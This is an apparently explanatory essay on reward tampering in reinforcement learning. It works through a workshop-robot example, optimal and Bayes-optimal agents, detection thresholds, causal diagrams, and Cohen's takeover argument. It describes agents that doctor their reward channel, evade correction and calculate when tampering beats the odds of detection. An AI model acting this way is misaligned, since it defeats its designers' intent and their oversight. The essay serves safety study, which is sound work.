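# Would a Reinforcement Learning Agent Tamper with Its Reward? Answers from Four Idealized Training Limits

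## What is reward tampering, and what are the four training limits?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest numerical score, called the reward. An agent tampers with its reward when it raises the score by interfering with whatever produces it, instead of doing the task the score was meant to measure. AI safety researchers have long disagreed about whether a trained agent would do this. Much of the disagreement depends on what each side assumes unlimited training would be like.

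### Rewards, policies and the reward process

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state and the agent picks an action, and together these determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state has a reward, and an episode is a finite sequence of steps. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of the rewards over an episode, averaged over the random outcomes. An optimal policy for an environment is one with the highest expected total reward in it.

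*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy example in which an agent walks around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The state is the position of everything on the grid, an action is a step in some direction, and "push the nearest diamond toward the goal" is a policy, though perhaps not an optimal one.

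The model assumes that the reward comes from outside the agent. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a set of study notes, says the agent may know exactly how its reward is computed, but the computation must be "beyond its ability to change arbitrarily" because it defines the task. This assumption is harmless in theory, but in a real system something physical has to compute the reward. That usually involves sensors, code running on a nearby computer, often human raters, and the wiring between them. This whole chain is called the reward process, or reward channel, and it is part of the same world that the agent acts on.

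Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish two quantities that the textbook model treats as one. The received reward (they call it "observed") is the number the reward process sends to the agent. The intended reward is the number the designers would want the agent to get, given what it has done. The distinction matters only when the two numbers differ. The received reward at time t is R(S_t; θ_t) and the intended reward is R(S_t; θ*), where S_t is the state, θ_t is the settings of the reward function installed at that moment, and θ* is the settings the designers had in mind. A standard agent maximizes the sum of the received rewards.

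### Gaming the reward and tampering with it

They can differ because the designers wrote the wrong rule. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) recounts the well-known case of an AI that was meant to win a boat race but learned to circle one spot, repeatedly collecting a stray reward instead of heading for the finish. The reward process worked as built. Getting high reward through an unintended solution while leaving the reward process intact is called specification gaming. Current language models do this a good deal, as *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) documents.

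Majha and colleagues compare the boat with an imaginary cleaning agent that gets more reward the less dirt it observes. The reward is stored somewhere in the agent's memory. If the agent can inspect and modify itself while running, it may find that address and write in the highest value the format allows, which is reward tampering. A more careful definition of "dirt" would not have helped, since the agent overwrites whatever reward the definition produces. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that designers need better-specified rewards to address gaming, but that addressing tampering requires systems in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot gain control of it.

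The line between reward tampering and specification gaming is less sharp than these examples suggest. A bare Markov decision process specifies states and rewards, but not which actions count as tampering. Everitt and colleagues point out that someone has to say which part of the world counts as the reward function, and under what conditions they expected it to match the intended one (for instance, that the agent leaves the source code alone). Usage also varies. Anthropic treats tampering as an especially troubling form of specification gaming and compares it to hacking an employer's payroll system to add a zero to one's salary. Everitt and colleagues generally don't count gaming as tampering, though they grant that an agent that feeds its reward function false inputs is doing some of both.

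"Reward hacking" is looser still. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* criticizes the use of the term for both undesired behavior that a flawed training reward has reinforced and cheating on a task described in a user's prompt, which can happen even if no training reward ever favored cheating. The narrow sense of tampering is the useful one for asking where unlimited training leads, because tampering changes the reward process itself, so a single action can alter the reward for every later action.

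### Where an agent can interfere

The most direct target is the reward function, the code that turns information about the world into a number. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a capable agent could use it to set its own score. They count overwriting the function's output as the same kind of tampering as editing its code. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* separates the two, because editing the code changes the function, while overwriting the output changes the signal that enters the learning algorithm directly. The distinction is useful for building defenses, but the agent receives the same number either way.

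An agent can also tamper by feeding the reward function false inputs, without changing the function itself. For example, a self-driving car might discover a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have reached its destination, and so stop driving. An extreme case is the "delusion box", a hypothetical device that an AI builds around itself and its reward function to control all of the function's inputs. Ordinary actions change inputs too, as when a robot turns its head and changes what its camera shows. Everitt and colleagues therefore define this kind of tampering by how inputs relate to the features of the world that matter for the task. Designers expect that relationship to vary within a certain range, which allows for turning the camera but not for taping pictures of diamonds to the lens.

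When people supply the feedback, they are part of the reward process, and an agent can influence them. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms shift their users' emotional state to produce more "likes". If that is true, and the intended task is to serve useful content, then current systems already tamper in this way. An agent can also evade feedback. In one version of the rocks-and-diamonds world, the installed reward function wrongly favors rocks, and the agent can walk around a user who is ready to correct it.

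Some cases are hard to classify as gaming or tampering. Rogero recalls a simulated claw, trained to grab a ball, that hovered in front of the ball instead, fooling the human judge. The claw didn't alter the camera or the person, so this looks like gaming. But the judge still received false information about the task, and a slightly more elaborate version of the trick would be input tampering by any definition.

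"Wireheading", the older and looser word for reward tampering, goes back to experiments by Olds and Milner (1954), reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. The experiments began when Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the place where its brain had been electrically stimulated. The experimenters built an apparatus that let the rat trigger the current itself, and, according to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, the rat worked for the stimulation energetically and persistently.

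### The workshop example

A small numerical example makes the arguments easier to compare. A robot works in a workshop, and an episode lasts 10 steps. Each step of work gives a reward of 0.6, both received and intended. The robot can also spend one step tampering with its reward channel, which gives a reward of 0. The channel then reads its maximum of 1.0 on every remaining step, but the robot does no more work, so the intended reward on those steps is 0. Nobody notices the tampering or repairs the channel during the episode, and late steps count as much as early ones.

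A robot that always works collects 10 × 0.6 = 6.0, received and intended. One that tampers at once gets nothing on step 1 and 1.0 on each of the other nine steps, for a received total of 9.0 and an intended total of 0. In general, a robot that works until it tampers on step k has totals of

received: 0.6 × (k − 1) + (10 − k)

intended: 0.6 × (k − 1)

So with k = 4, the robot works for three steps, tampers on the fourth, and collects reward without working for the next six. It receives a total reward of 7.8, of which its designers would endorse 1.8.

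The robot in the example could attack any link of the channel. It might edit the scoring code, hold a photograph of finished parts up to the camera, or talk the foreman into giving top marks, and the rewards would be the same. The gap between 0.6 and 1.0 matters, though, because if honest work already earned the maximum on every step, tampering would use up a step and gain the robot nothing. Everitt and colleagues note in a footnote that, more generally, an agent has no reason to tamper with an installed reward function that already gives every state the maximum reward.

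### Four limits of training

The 9.0 and the 6.0 show only which behavior receives more reward. Predicting what a robot would do also requires an account of where its policy comes from. The literature on tampering contains at least four idealized accounts, each of which pushes some things to an extreme and holds others fixed.

The optimal policy of a known environment is the limit of complete knowledge. Before its first step, the agent knows all the rules of the world, including what the channel will read after tampering, and it has all the computing power it needs to work out the best plan. Murphy's (2024) survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning*, has a separate section on solving for the optimal policy in a known model, apart from methods that learn from samples. Convergence theorems connect this limit to training. They show that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the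 value of each action in each state, converges to the same optimal policy in any finite Markov decision process, provided it can explore forever. People who use the optimal policy to predict what training leads to are assuming this unlimited exploration, whether or not they realize it.

A Bayes-optimal agent still has unlimited computing power, but its knowledge is limited. It has a fixed prior, the set of probabilities it initially assigns to the different environments it might be in. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and it follows the policy with the highest expected total reward, taking into account the value of what it will learn along the way. The most extreme agent of this type is AIXI, a theoretical model that Majha and colleagues take as their starting point. AIXI treats every program that could be generating its observations as a hypothesis and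 gives a program of length l a weight of 2^(−l), so shorter programs count for more. In the workshop, the relevant uncertainty is about what produces the reward. A robot that has only ever worked has seen a string of 0.6s, which fit both a distal hypothesis (the work earns the reward) and a proximal one (the reading at the end of the channel does). *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* analyzes an agent with this uncertainty.

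A third idealization lets training run forever but limits its coverage, meaning which situations and actions the training data includes, and how often. For example, the workshop robot might train for a billion episodes without ever touching the channel. Its policy may be flawless in every situation it has encountered, but the data contains nothing about what follows tampering. If the robot later gets an opportunity to tamper, what it does depends on the learning method's inductive bias, which is whatever makes the method prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well. This limit perhaps has the most familiar real counterpart of the four. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying certain exploits that training would have reinforced.

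Another limit instead allows plenty of data, including data on tampering, but restricts the policy's capacity, which is how much it can store or compute however it is trained. *Optimality and Approximation*, another set of study notes, names the two main practical constraints: the computation an agent can perform in a single time step and the memory it has. In a tiny problem, a table can hold a separate entry for every state. Most interesting problems have too many states for that, so a policy has to use the same parameters for many states and will get some of them wrong. The workshop alone would fit in a table, so limited capacity matters there only if the same policy also has to handle a larger world around it.

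Real systems fall short of all these idealizations at once, with partial knowledge, rough beliefs, patchy data and a finite network. This is a reason to be careful about assuming that training approaches any single limit.

### What "would it tamper?" can mean

Even with a limit chosen, the question has several readings, and people who give opposite answers are sometimes answering different ones.

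Whether an agent would tamper with its reward can be a question about which policy scores highest on an objective, given the payoffs and the agent's beliefs, if it has any. This is a mathematical question, and it has an answer even if no training takes place. Everitt and colleagues work mostly at this level. They say an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper when it is able to tamper and doing so would increase the reward it receives. They study when this happens using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that show which variables an agent's choices can affect. They describe their focus as "solely on outer alignment", meaning the objective that training uses, and not whether a trained system would adopt that objective as its own.

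It can also be a question about what a learning process produces, in which case the details of the process matter. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a model in which a pattern of computation inside an AI gains influence to the extent that the behavior it causes leads training to strengthen it. In one of its examples, an AI edits the rewards stored in its log files, but the learning algorithm takes its rewards from somewhere else, so training does not reinforce the edit. If the edit had changed the rewards that the algorithm uses, training would have strengthened it like any other rewarded action. Training can therefore reinforce one act of tampering and not another that looks the same from outside, and it can reinforce tampering only if the agent happens to try it.

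Finally, the question can be about what a system wants. A reward-seeker is a trained policy that chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward, and it is hard to identify from its successes alone. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, which during training looked the same as wanting the coin. The paper adds that reward hacking and reward-seeking do not imply each other. A model may skip difficult tests out of a narrow learned habit without representing the reward process, while a reward-seeker may behave impeccably as long as it believes that good behavior is what earns reward.

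If the workshop robot tampers on step 1, it might want high readings, it might have stumbled on tampering with the wiring early in training and kept doing it, or it might want control of the channel so that nobody can use it to retrain the robot toward other ends. If it works for all ten steps, it might care about the work, or it might never have discovered that it can reach the channel. We can use a theorem about optimal policies to determine which of these robots receives the most reward. To predict which one training would produce, we also need premises about learning, and most of the disagreement is about those premises.

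## Would the optimal policy of a known environment tamper?

In the workshop example, the optimal policy would tamper on the first step. An agent that tampers on step k receives a total reward of 0.6(k − 1) + (10 − k), which simplifies to 9.4 − 0.4k. Each step of delay lowers this total by 0.4, the difference between a doctored reading and an honest one. The total is therefore largest at k = 1, where it is 9.0, compared with 6.0 for honest work.

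Dynamic programming, the standard way to solve a known environment, gives the same answer and also covers situations that the best plan would never reach. It starts at the last step, where working yields 0.6 and tampering yields 0, so the robot should work. It then moves backward. With two steps left, working yields 1.2 and tampering 1.0. With three left, tampering yields more, 2.0 to 1.8, and it remains better at every earlier step. So a robot that has worked for seven steps should still tamper on the eighth, but one that has worked for eight should keep working.

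*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* gives a more general proof. Its agent has a manipulating action that is available in every state and always yields the maximum reward of 1, while honest actions yield at most some r below 1. Each step of delay shrinks a reward's weight by the discount factor γ. An agent that manipulates forever receives 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the maximum possible. An agent that takes one honest action first gets at most r now and at most γ/(1 − γ) later, so it falls short by at least 1 − r. The optimal policy therefore manipulates in every state. This holds for every γ only because manipulating gives the maximum reward immediately. The workshop robot has to give up a step's reward first, so whether tampering is optimal for it depends on how much time remains.

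Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, assumes an action that permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward. This assumption is part of a proof that, across a certain class of environments, no single reward function can make a reward-maximizing agent reliably accept correction and shutdown. Tampering can be optimal with a smaller constant, as it is in the workshop, where 1.0 is less than twice 0.6.

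### When tampering stops paying

Suppose that someone checks the channel just as the robot tampers, catches it with probability d, and, if it is caught, cuts off all reward for the rest of the episode. Tampering at once is now worth 9(1 − d) on average, which beats the 6.0 from never tampering only if d is below 1/3. The best policy is always to tamper immediately or never. Tampering on step k is worth 0.6(k − 1) + (1 − d)(10 − k), which rises with k only if d is above 0.4, and even then reaches only 5.4 on the last step.

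The threshold depends on how many steps remain:

| Steps left | Work to the end | Tamper now, undetected | Tampering pays if d is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | never pays |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 60.0 | 99.0 | 0.39 |

Longer episodes make tampering harder to deter, but a 40% chance of detection is enough at any length, because the robot then expects at most 0.6 per step from a tampered channel.

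Raising the reward for honest work also changes the answer. If work yielded w per step instead of 0.6, the ten-step robot would tamper only if 9 > 10w, or w < 0.9. If w is 1, tampering never yields more reward than working, however long the episode. But in an episode of 1,000 steps, tampering yields more for any w below 0.999, and a robot that sometimes fails at its task will usually average less than that per step.

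Whether the optimal policy tampers also depends on how many steps of future reward the objective counts. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a gridworld in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can push in both boxes and collect the reward twice. The researchers computed policies for different horizons by value iteration, a form of dynamic programming. The agent blocked the camera when the horizon was long, but not when it was one step. The one-step agent could still do the task because it received an extra reward for moves that looked useful in advance.

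The same thing happens in the workshop. A robot that counts only its next two rewards keeps working, because working yields 1.2 and tampering 1.0. One that counts three tampers, because working yields 1.8 and tampering 2.0. The short-sighted robot is not optimal for the full episode. It receives 3.0 less reward than it would by tampering, but its designers get 6.0 of intended reward.

A designer could also penalize tampering, and in the workshop any penalty above 3.0 would be enough to prevent it. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) computes such penalties for an agent that has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agent also has three artificial "needs" that grow over time, and it gains reward whenever they fall and loses reward whenever they rise. An extra action tampers with the input to the reward function by resetting all the needs to zero without the agent doing anything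 useful. On a small grid, the optimal policy uses this action once if the needs grow slowly, gaining only 0.012, and twice if they grow faster, gaining only 0.048. Penalties above 0.0114 and 0.035 per use, respectively, stop the tampering.

Metoyer's optimal agent also reaches the goal in all of these cases. Rises and falls in the agent's needs cancel out over an episode, so the total reward from relieving them can't exceed the need it started with. Reaching the goal gives more reward than that, and resetting the needs takes only one step, so the best plan includes both. The workshop robot has to choose between tampering and working, but that is a stipulation of the example. In general, an optimal policy that tampers may still do all, some or none of the task.

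### What a causal influence diagram can show

Arithmetic like this requires exact numbers, which designers of real systems rarely have. Causal influence diagrams let us reason about incentives without those numbers. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent the quantities it maximizes, and circles represent everything else. A solid arrow from one node to another means that the first can causally affect the second. A dotted arrow from a node to a decision means that the agent knows that node's value when it decides.

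Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. In the causal diagram, arrows run from the choice of posts to the user's opinions and from those opinions to the clicks. The system may therefore have an incentive to change the user's opinions, for instance to make clicks easier to predict. If the designers instead reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, no path leads from the opinions to the reward, and the incentive disappears.

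Formally, this is an instrumental control incentive. Roughly, an agent has one on a variable X if changing how its decision affects X, while holding fixed the decision's effects through other routes, would change its expected reward. The paper proves that a diagram with a single decision (which can be the choice of a whole policy) admits such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the reward.

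A diagram "admits" an incentive if the incentive exists for at least one set of numbers that fits the diagram. If there is no path, no set of numbers can create the incentive. If there is a path, the incentive may or may not exist. In the workshop, the diagram is the same for w = 0.6 and w = 1, with one path from the robot's action through the work to the reward and another through the channel. Yet the optimal robot tampers when w = 0.6 but not when w = 1.

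Diagrams also can't compare incentives, as *Agent Incentives* acknowledges. If the robot faces a 50% chance of detection, control of the channel is still useful to it, but the risk outweighs the benefit, which only a calculation can show. The diagram also needs the right arrows, and an engineer who doesn't know that the robot can reach the wiring will leave out the most important one.

Everitt and colleagues model tampering by adding the settings of the installed reward function to an ordinary Markov decision process, as variables θ₁, θ₂, and so on, which can change from step to step. The next settings depend on the current settings, the intended settings, the state and the agent's action, so the model covers both a user who corrects the reward function and an agent that interferes with it. Two short paths lead from the first action A₁ to the next reward R₂. The designers want the agent to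 earn reward through the state of the world, A₁ → S₂ → R₂. The path through the settings, A₁ → θ₂ → R₂, is tampering.

From this they conclude that a standard agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper, and for the reason just given the diagram can't support a stronger conclusion. Such diagrams are more useful for checking a proposed fix. For example, Farquhar and colleagues use one to prove that an agent trained only on its immediate reward has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it may still want to mislead whoever supplies that immediate reward. Having agents score their plans with their present reward function is another attempt to break the path through θ.

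### Rocks and diamonds

To show that the incentive can really be present, Everitt and colleagues need an example with numbers, and they return to their grid of rocks and diamonds. This version has two settings, one for each kind of object, and the reward at each step is

θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

Each setting is either −1 or +1. The designers want diamonds, so the intended settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the reward function starts with these reversed. When the agent steps on the user's tile in the grid, both settings change to their intended values. Each setting also has its own tile, which flips it between −1 and +1 whenever the agent steps there. The designers are relying on the agent to visit the user's tile and avoid the other two.

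An optimal standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and then collects the rocks as well as the diamonds. The grid as drawn holds one diamond and two rocks. Once the agent has brought in everything worth bringing, its reward per step is 1 under the intended settings (from the diamond), 2 under the initial settings (from the rocks), and 3 with both settings at +1. The detour to change the settings is short, since the agent can avoid the user and flip the diamond setting with a single visit. As in the workshop, the detour is worth taking only if the episode is long enough for the extra reward to make up for the lost steps.

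Under the intended settings, one diamond and two rocks are worth 1 − 2 = −1 per step, so the designers would have done better with an agent that stood still. The tampering robot in the workshop only stops being useful, but the agent here keeps working hard, partly on something the designers wanted it to avoid.

A learning agent can find this kind of solution by itself. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe a variant in which the rules of the game are words on the grid that the agent can push around. The reward initially favors diamonds, but there are more rocks. A standard reinforcement learning agent quickly discovered that it could get more reward by pushing the reward word and then collecting rocks. The world is tiny, so the agent was almost certain to try the relevant moves.

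### Why a learner might end up at the optimum

The main theoretical link between training and the optimal policy is a convergence theorem. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved it for an algorithm that starts out knowing nothing about how its world works. The algorithm keeps a table with an entry Q(x, a) for every state x and action a. The entry estimates the total reward from taking action a in state x and acting as well as possible afterward. Each time the agent tries a in x, receives reward r and lands in state y, it adjusts the entry:

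Q(x, a) ← (1 − α) Q(x, a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(y, b)]

The new estimate combines the old one with the reward just received and the highest entry for the new state. The learning rate α sets how much weight the new experience gets.

By the theorem, every entry converges to its true optimal value with probability 1 under certain conditions. The world must have finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and fixed rules. The agent must store its estimates in a lookup table, with one entry per state-action pair. For each pair, the learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. Rates of 1/2 on the first visit, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on meet this requirement. The rates then stay large enough to overcome any initial error, but shrink fast enough for random noise to average out.

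Above all, the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that this is a strong condition, but point out that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one when outcomes are random.

Their proof shows why the condition matters. Watkins and Dayan imagine each experience written on a card, with the cards stacked in order and the initial guesses on the bottom card. To simulate an action in a state, we search down from the top for a card where the agent took that action in that state. A biased coin flip determines whether we replay that card or keep looking. They show that the learner's table always holds the exact optimal values for this artificial card world. As the deck grows, the card world comes to resemble the real one, so its optimal values approach the real ones. If the deck has no card for tampering, the search reaches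 the bottom and returns the initial guess.

The workshop meets the conditions if the robot repeats the episode forever and keeps experimenting. The state consists of the current step number and whether the robot has tampered yet, which gives 19 reachable states. The theorem as stated requires future rewards to count for less, and the workshop does not discount them, but Watkins and Dayan sketch an extension to undiscounted problems that are certain to end.

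The true values on step 1 are 9.0 for tampering and 8.6 for working. The value for working is high because the robot is assumed to act optimally afterward, which means tampering on step 2. The theorem guarantees that the errors in both estimates eventually fall below 0.2 and stay there, which is enough to give tampering the higher entry. From then on, whenever the robot takes the action with the higher entry on step 1, it tampers.

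*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the general version of this last step: when the table converges, the policy that picks the highest entry becomes optimal in the limit. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) verified the convergence of Q-learning in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

Q-learning is convenient for proofs because it can learn about the best behavior while the agent does something else, such as acting at random. Singh and colleagues contrast it with "on-policy" methods, which learn only from the behavior they are carrying out. Convergence proofs for on-policy methods must specify in more detail how the agent explores.

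### Are optimal policies worth studying?

Researchers disagree about how much optimal policies tell us about real training. People who study them can point to the convergence theorems, which show that several standard algorithms approach the optimum if they run for long enough. If a design tampers at the optimum, its designers are relying on training to stop short of it. That may be reasonable, but they should be able to explain why training will stop short, and why it still would with ten times the compute. Everitt and colleagues want design principles that hold however capable agents become, so for their purposes the optimum is the natural place to test them.

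In the workshop, policies that come close to the maximum received reward must also tamper, however they were found. An honest policy can receive at most 6.0, and any policy can receive at most 9.0. A robot that tampers in a fraction p of its episodes therefore averages at most 6 + 3p, so one that averages 8.7 must tamper in at least 90% of them.

The reply is that real systems don't come close to meeting the conditions. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so training can't try each of them once, let alone infinitely often. A physical robot that tried every action in every state would soon wreck itself. The proof assumes that the estimates are stored in a table, so it doesn't cover neural networks, and Watkins showed that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly when the estimates are stored in other ways. An agent that can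 change its own training process might set its learning rate to zero, which violates the theorem's assumptions. It might also foresee how pressing the reward button would change it, and so avoid pressing it.

A deeper objection is that an optimal policy may not be a more extreme version of a skilled one. Suppose a six-digit code protects the workshop's reward channel. The optimal policy of the known environment types the correct code on the first try, because the code is part of the environment's rules, all of which are known. A Q-learner with a separate action for each code would also eventually learn to enter the correct one, by trying all million codes repeatedly. Neither resembles how a capable robot would get past a lock. The code might well stop a real robot, and we can't learn from the optimal policy whether it would.

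I think this objection is right about prediction, and it gets stronger as the environment gets richer.

 It has less force against a narrower use of the optimum, which is to check whether a design gives tampering any advantage at all.

A trained policy may still track reward even when the theorem's conditions fail. In *when is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of when the infinite limit is a fair approximation, the writer Gwern compares two networks that learn to choose between two levers, only one of which gives reward. A network with no memory learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it if the levers are swapped after training. A network with a memory of its past rewards, trained on many such swaps, switches levers after a few failures, even though its weights no longer change. The same simple training algorithm produced both. Whether a trained policy tracks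 reward depends on the tasks, the memory and the amount of training, and a theorem about tables doesn't settle any of these.

Trained agents can also do worse than the optimum would suggest. In all 200 layouts checked of Metoyer's full-sized key-and-door task, reaching the goal earned more reward than an agent could get without reaching it. An optimal agent would tamper once or twice and then reach the goal, so a designer who looked only at the optimal policy would expect the tampering action to be nearly harmless. Metoyer trained neural networks on the task with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Without the tampering action, 71 of 80 training runs learned the task, but with it, only 2 of 80 did. With a penalty of 0.01 per use, slightly below the level at which the small-grid optimum stops tampering, 17 of 20 runs still failed. Every run learned the task only when the penalty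 was raised to 0.1.

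## Would a Bayes-optimal agent tamper if it were unsure what produces its reward?

A Bayes-optimal agent, unlike the optimal policy of a known environment, has only beliefs about what the reward channel will read after tampering. Whether it tampers depends on how likely it thinks tampering is to work, how much reward is still at stake, and whether it can return to its task if tampering fails.

### The magic box and the camera

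Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made the best-known argument about such an agent in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). It starts from a thought experiment, which Cohen explains at length in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. We want an AI to make the number go up. To get the number into the computer the AI runs on, we point a camera at the box, run software that recognizes the digits, and give the result to the agent as its reward.

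The magic box lets us set aside the problem of choosing a bad objective. The number it displays is exactly what we want to maximize, so if the agent still goes wrong, a more careful definition of "good" would not have helped.

The agent has to learn from experience how its actions lead to reward. Under the distal hypothesis, the reward equals the number on the box, while under the proximal hypothesis, it equals the number in the camera's image. Other hypotheses are possible, such as that the reward equals the number sent down the wire after the software reads the digits, but these two are enough to show the problem. If nothing has ever come between the camera and the box, the two numbers have always been the same, so both hypotheses explain every reward the agent has received.

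More experience of the same kind doesn't help the agent tell the two hypotheses apart. By Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to it. Here both assigned probability 1 to every reward, so the ratio is 1 and the odds never change, however many rewards the agent sees. To learn which hypothesis is true, the agent has to make the two numbers differ, for instance by holding a piece of paper with another number on it in front of the lens.

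The agent cannot know in advance how that experiment will turn out, but the computer calculates the reward from the camera's image, so the reward will match the paper and refute the distal hypothesis. No experiment could refute the proximal hypothesis in the same way, because anything that happens to the box reaches the agent only through the camera. The paper's central claim is that the agent may conclude that what satisfied us was the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that". The University of Oxford's summary, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, gives the example of an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a smile, and that tries gluing a photograph of a smiling person onto the lens.

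### The workshop robot in doubt

The workshop robot assigns probability p to the proximal hypothesis. If the distal hypothesis is true, tampering with the channel gains the robot nothing. Honest work earns 6.0 under either hypothesis.

Suppose first that tampering is irreversible, so a robot that tampers on step 1 can never go back to work. Its expected reward from tampering is then 9.0 if the proximal hypothesis is true and 0 if the distal hypothesis is true. The robot tampers when 9p exceeds 6, that is, when p is above 2/3.

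Now suppose that the robot can change its mind. It spends step 1 tampering at the channel's control panel and reads the reward it gets on step 2. If the reading is 1.0, it leaves things as they are and collects 9.0 in total. If the reading is 0, it goes back to work for the remaining eight steps and collects 8 × 0.6 = 4.8. Its expected total is

9p + 4.8(1 − p),

which is more than 6 when p is above 2/7, or about 0.29. A robot that considers the distal hypothesis twice as likely as the proximal one will therefore tamper, just to find out.

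The lower threshold reflects the value of information. A failed test loses the robot two steps of work, or 1.2 in reward, while a successful one gains it 3.0. If p is 0.5, irreversible tampering has an expected reward of 4.5, so the robot would work and collect 6.0. If it can return to work after a failed test, testing has an expected reward of 6.9. Being able to learn from the test and act on the result is therefore worth 0.9 to the robot, so it tests instead of working.

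The cost of a failed test stays at 1.2 however long the episode is, but the gain from a successful one grows with every remaining step. With H steps, the robot tests if

p > 1.2 / (0.4H + 0.2).

| Steps in the episode | Irreversible: tampers if p is above | Reversible: tests if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.003 |

If tampering is irreversible, the robot would be committing the rest of the episode to one guess, so a long episode makes little difference and the threshold never drops below 0.6. If the robot can go back, a long enough episode makes even a remote possibility worth testing. Putting off the test by one step lowers its expected value by 0.4p, so the best plan is to test on the first step or not at all.

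The robot treats the test as a gamble, but in the workshop as defined, the channel reads 1.0 after tampering. Every robot that tests will therefore find that tampering works and keep the doctored channel for the rest of the episode, so the threshold for testing is in practice also the threshold for tampering.

Some arguments about Bayes-optimal agents leave out this doubt. Nayebi proves a tampering result for a Bayes-optimal policy, but the proof's rewiring action guarantees the higher reward, which amounts to setting p to 1. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls tampering a "uniquely rational solution" for an agent that takes reward maximization seriously. In the workshop, that is true of an agent that is nearly sure tampering will work or has enough time to find out.

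### Cohen's six assumptions

Cohen presents the argument as a set of numbered assumptions, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can point to the one they reject. As he gives them to Hear This Idea, they are roughly these:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes understanding the value of information.
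3. It does not start out regarding the distal hypothesis as far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Experiments to tell them apart are cheap.
5. With a rich enough set of actions, some plan would let the agent take over the world, and so secure its reward for good.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent at any game it is possible to win.

Assumptions 1 to 4 imply that the agent will run the experiment and then maximize what its camera sees. Adding assumptions 5 and 6 makes the result catastrophic.

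A Bayes-optimal agent satisfies the first two assumptions by definition, since it has a probability for every hypothesis it can represent and plans with them perfectly. They are contentious only when the argument is applied to a trained system. To defend assumption 1, Cohen describes an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty rounds of each. To do well, it has to use the early rounds to guess what earns points and test its guesses, then use what it has learned in the remaining rounds. He grants that a policy for a narrow task may do well without such reasoning. He says he has designed an agent that violates assumption 2, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it unless someone makes a special effort to prevent this.

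The interviewers raise Alex Turner's well-known objection that reward is "not the optimization target". On this view, reward only selects among policies during training, and nothing requires the resulting policy to pursue it. Cohen replies that an agent which has to learn new tasks as it goes must treat some of its observations as evidence about what it should be doing, such as the score at the bottom of the screen in a video game. Whatever we call these observations, they arrive through a physical device that the agent can interfere with. This is a good reply for agents that keep learning about their goal after deployment, but it is much weaker for a policy that never sees a reward or a score after training.

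#### How plausible is the proximal hypothesis?

Assumption 3 matters most, and Cohen admits that it fails in some cases, such as for an agent that plays chess. The distal hypothesis, that reward comes from winning, is very simple. The proximal hypothesis is that the agent is on Earth, where a computer is simulating a chess game, and that reward arrives when this computer evaluates the game as won. Cohen considers this so much more complex that a rational agent would spend no time on it. The agent would also find it hard to test this hypothesis through chess moves.

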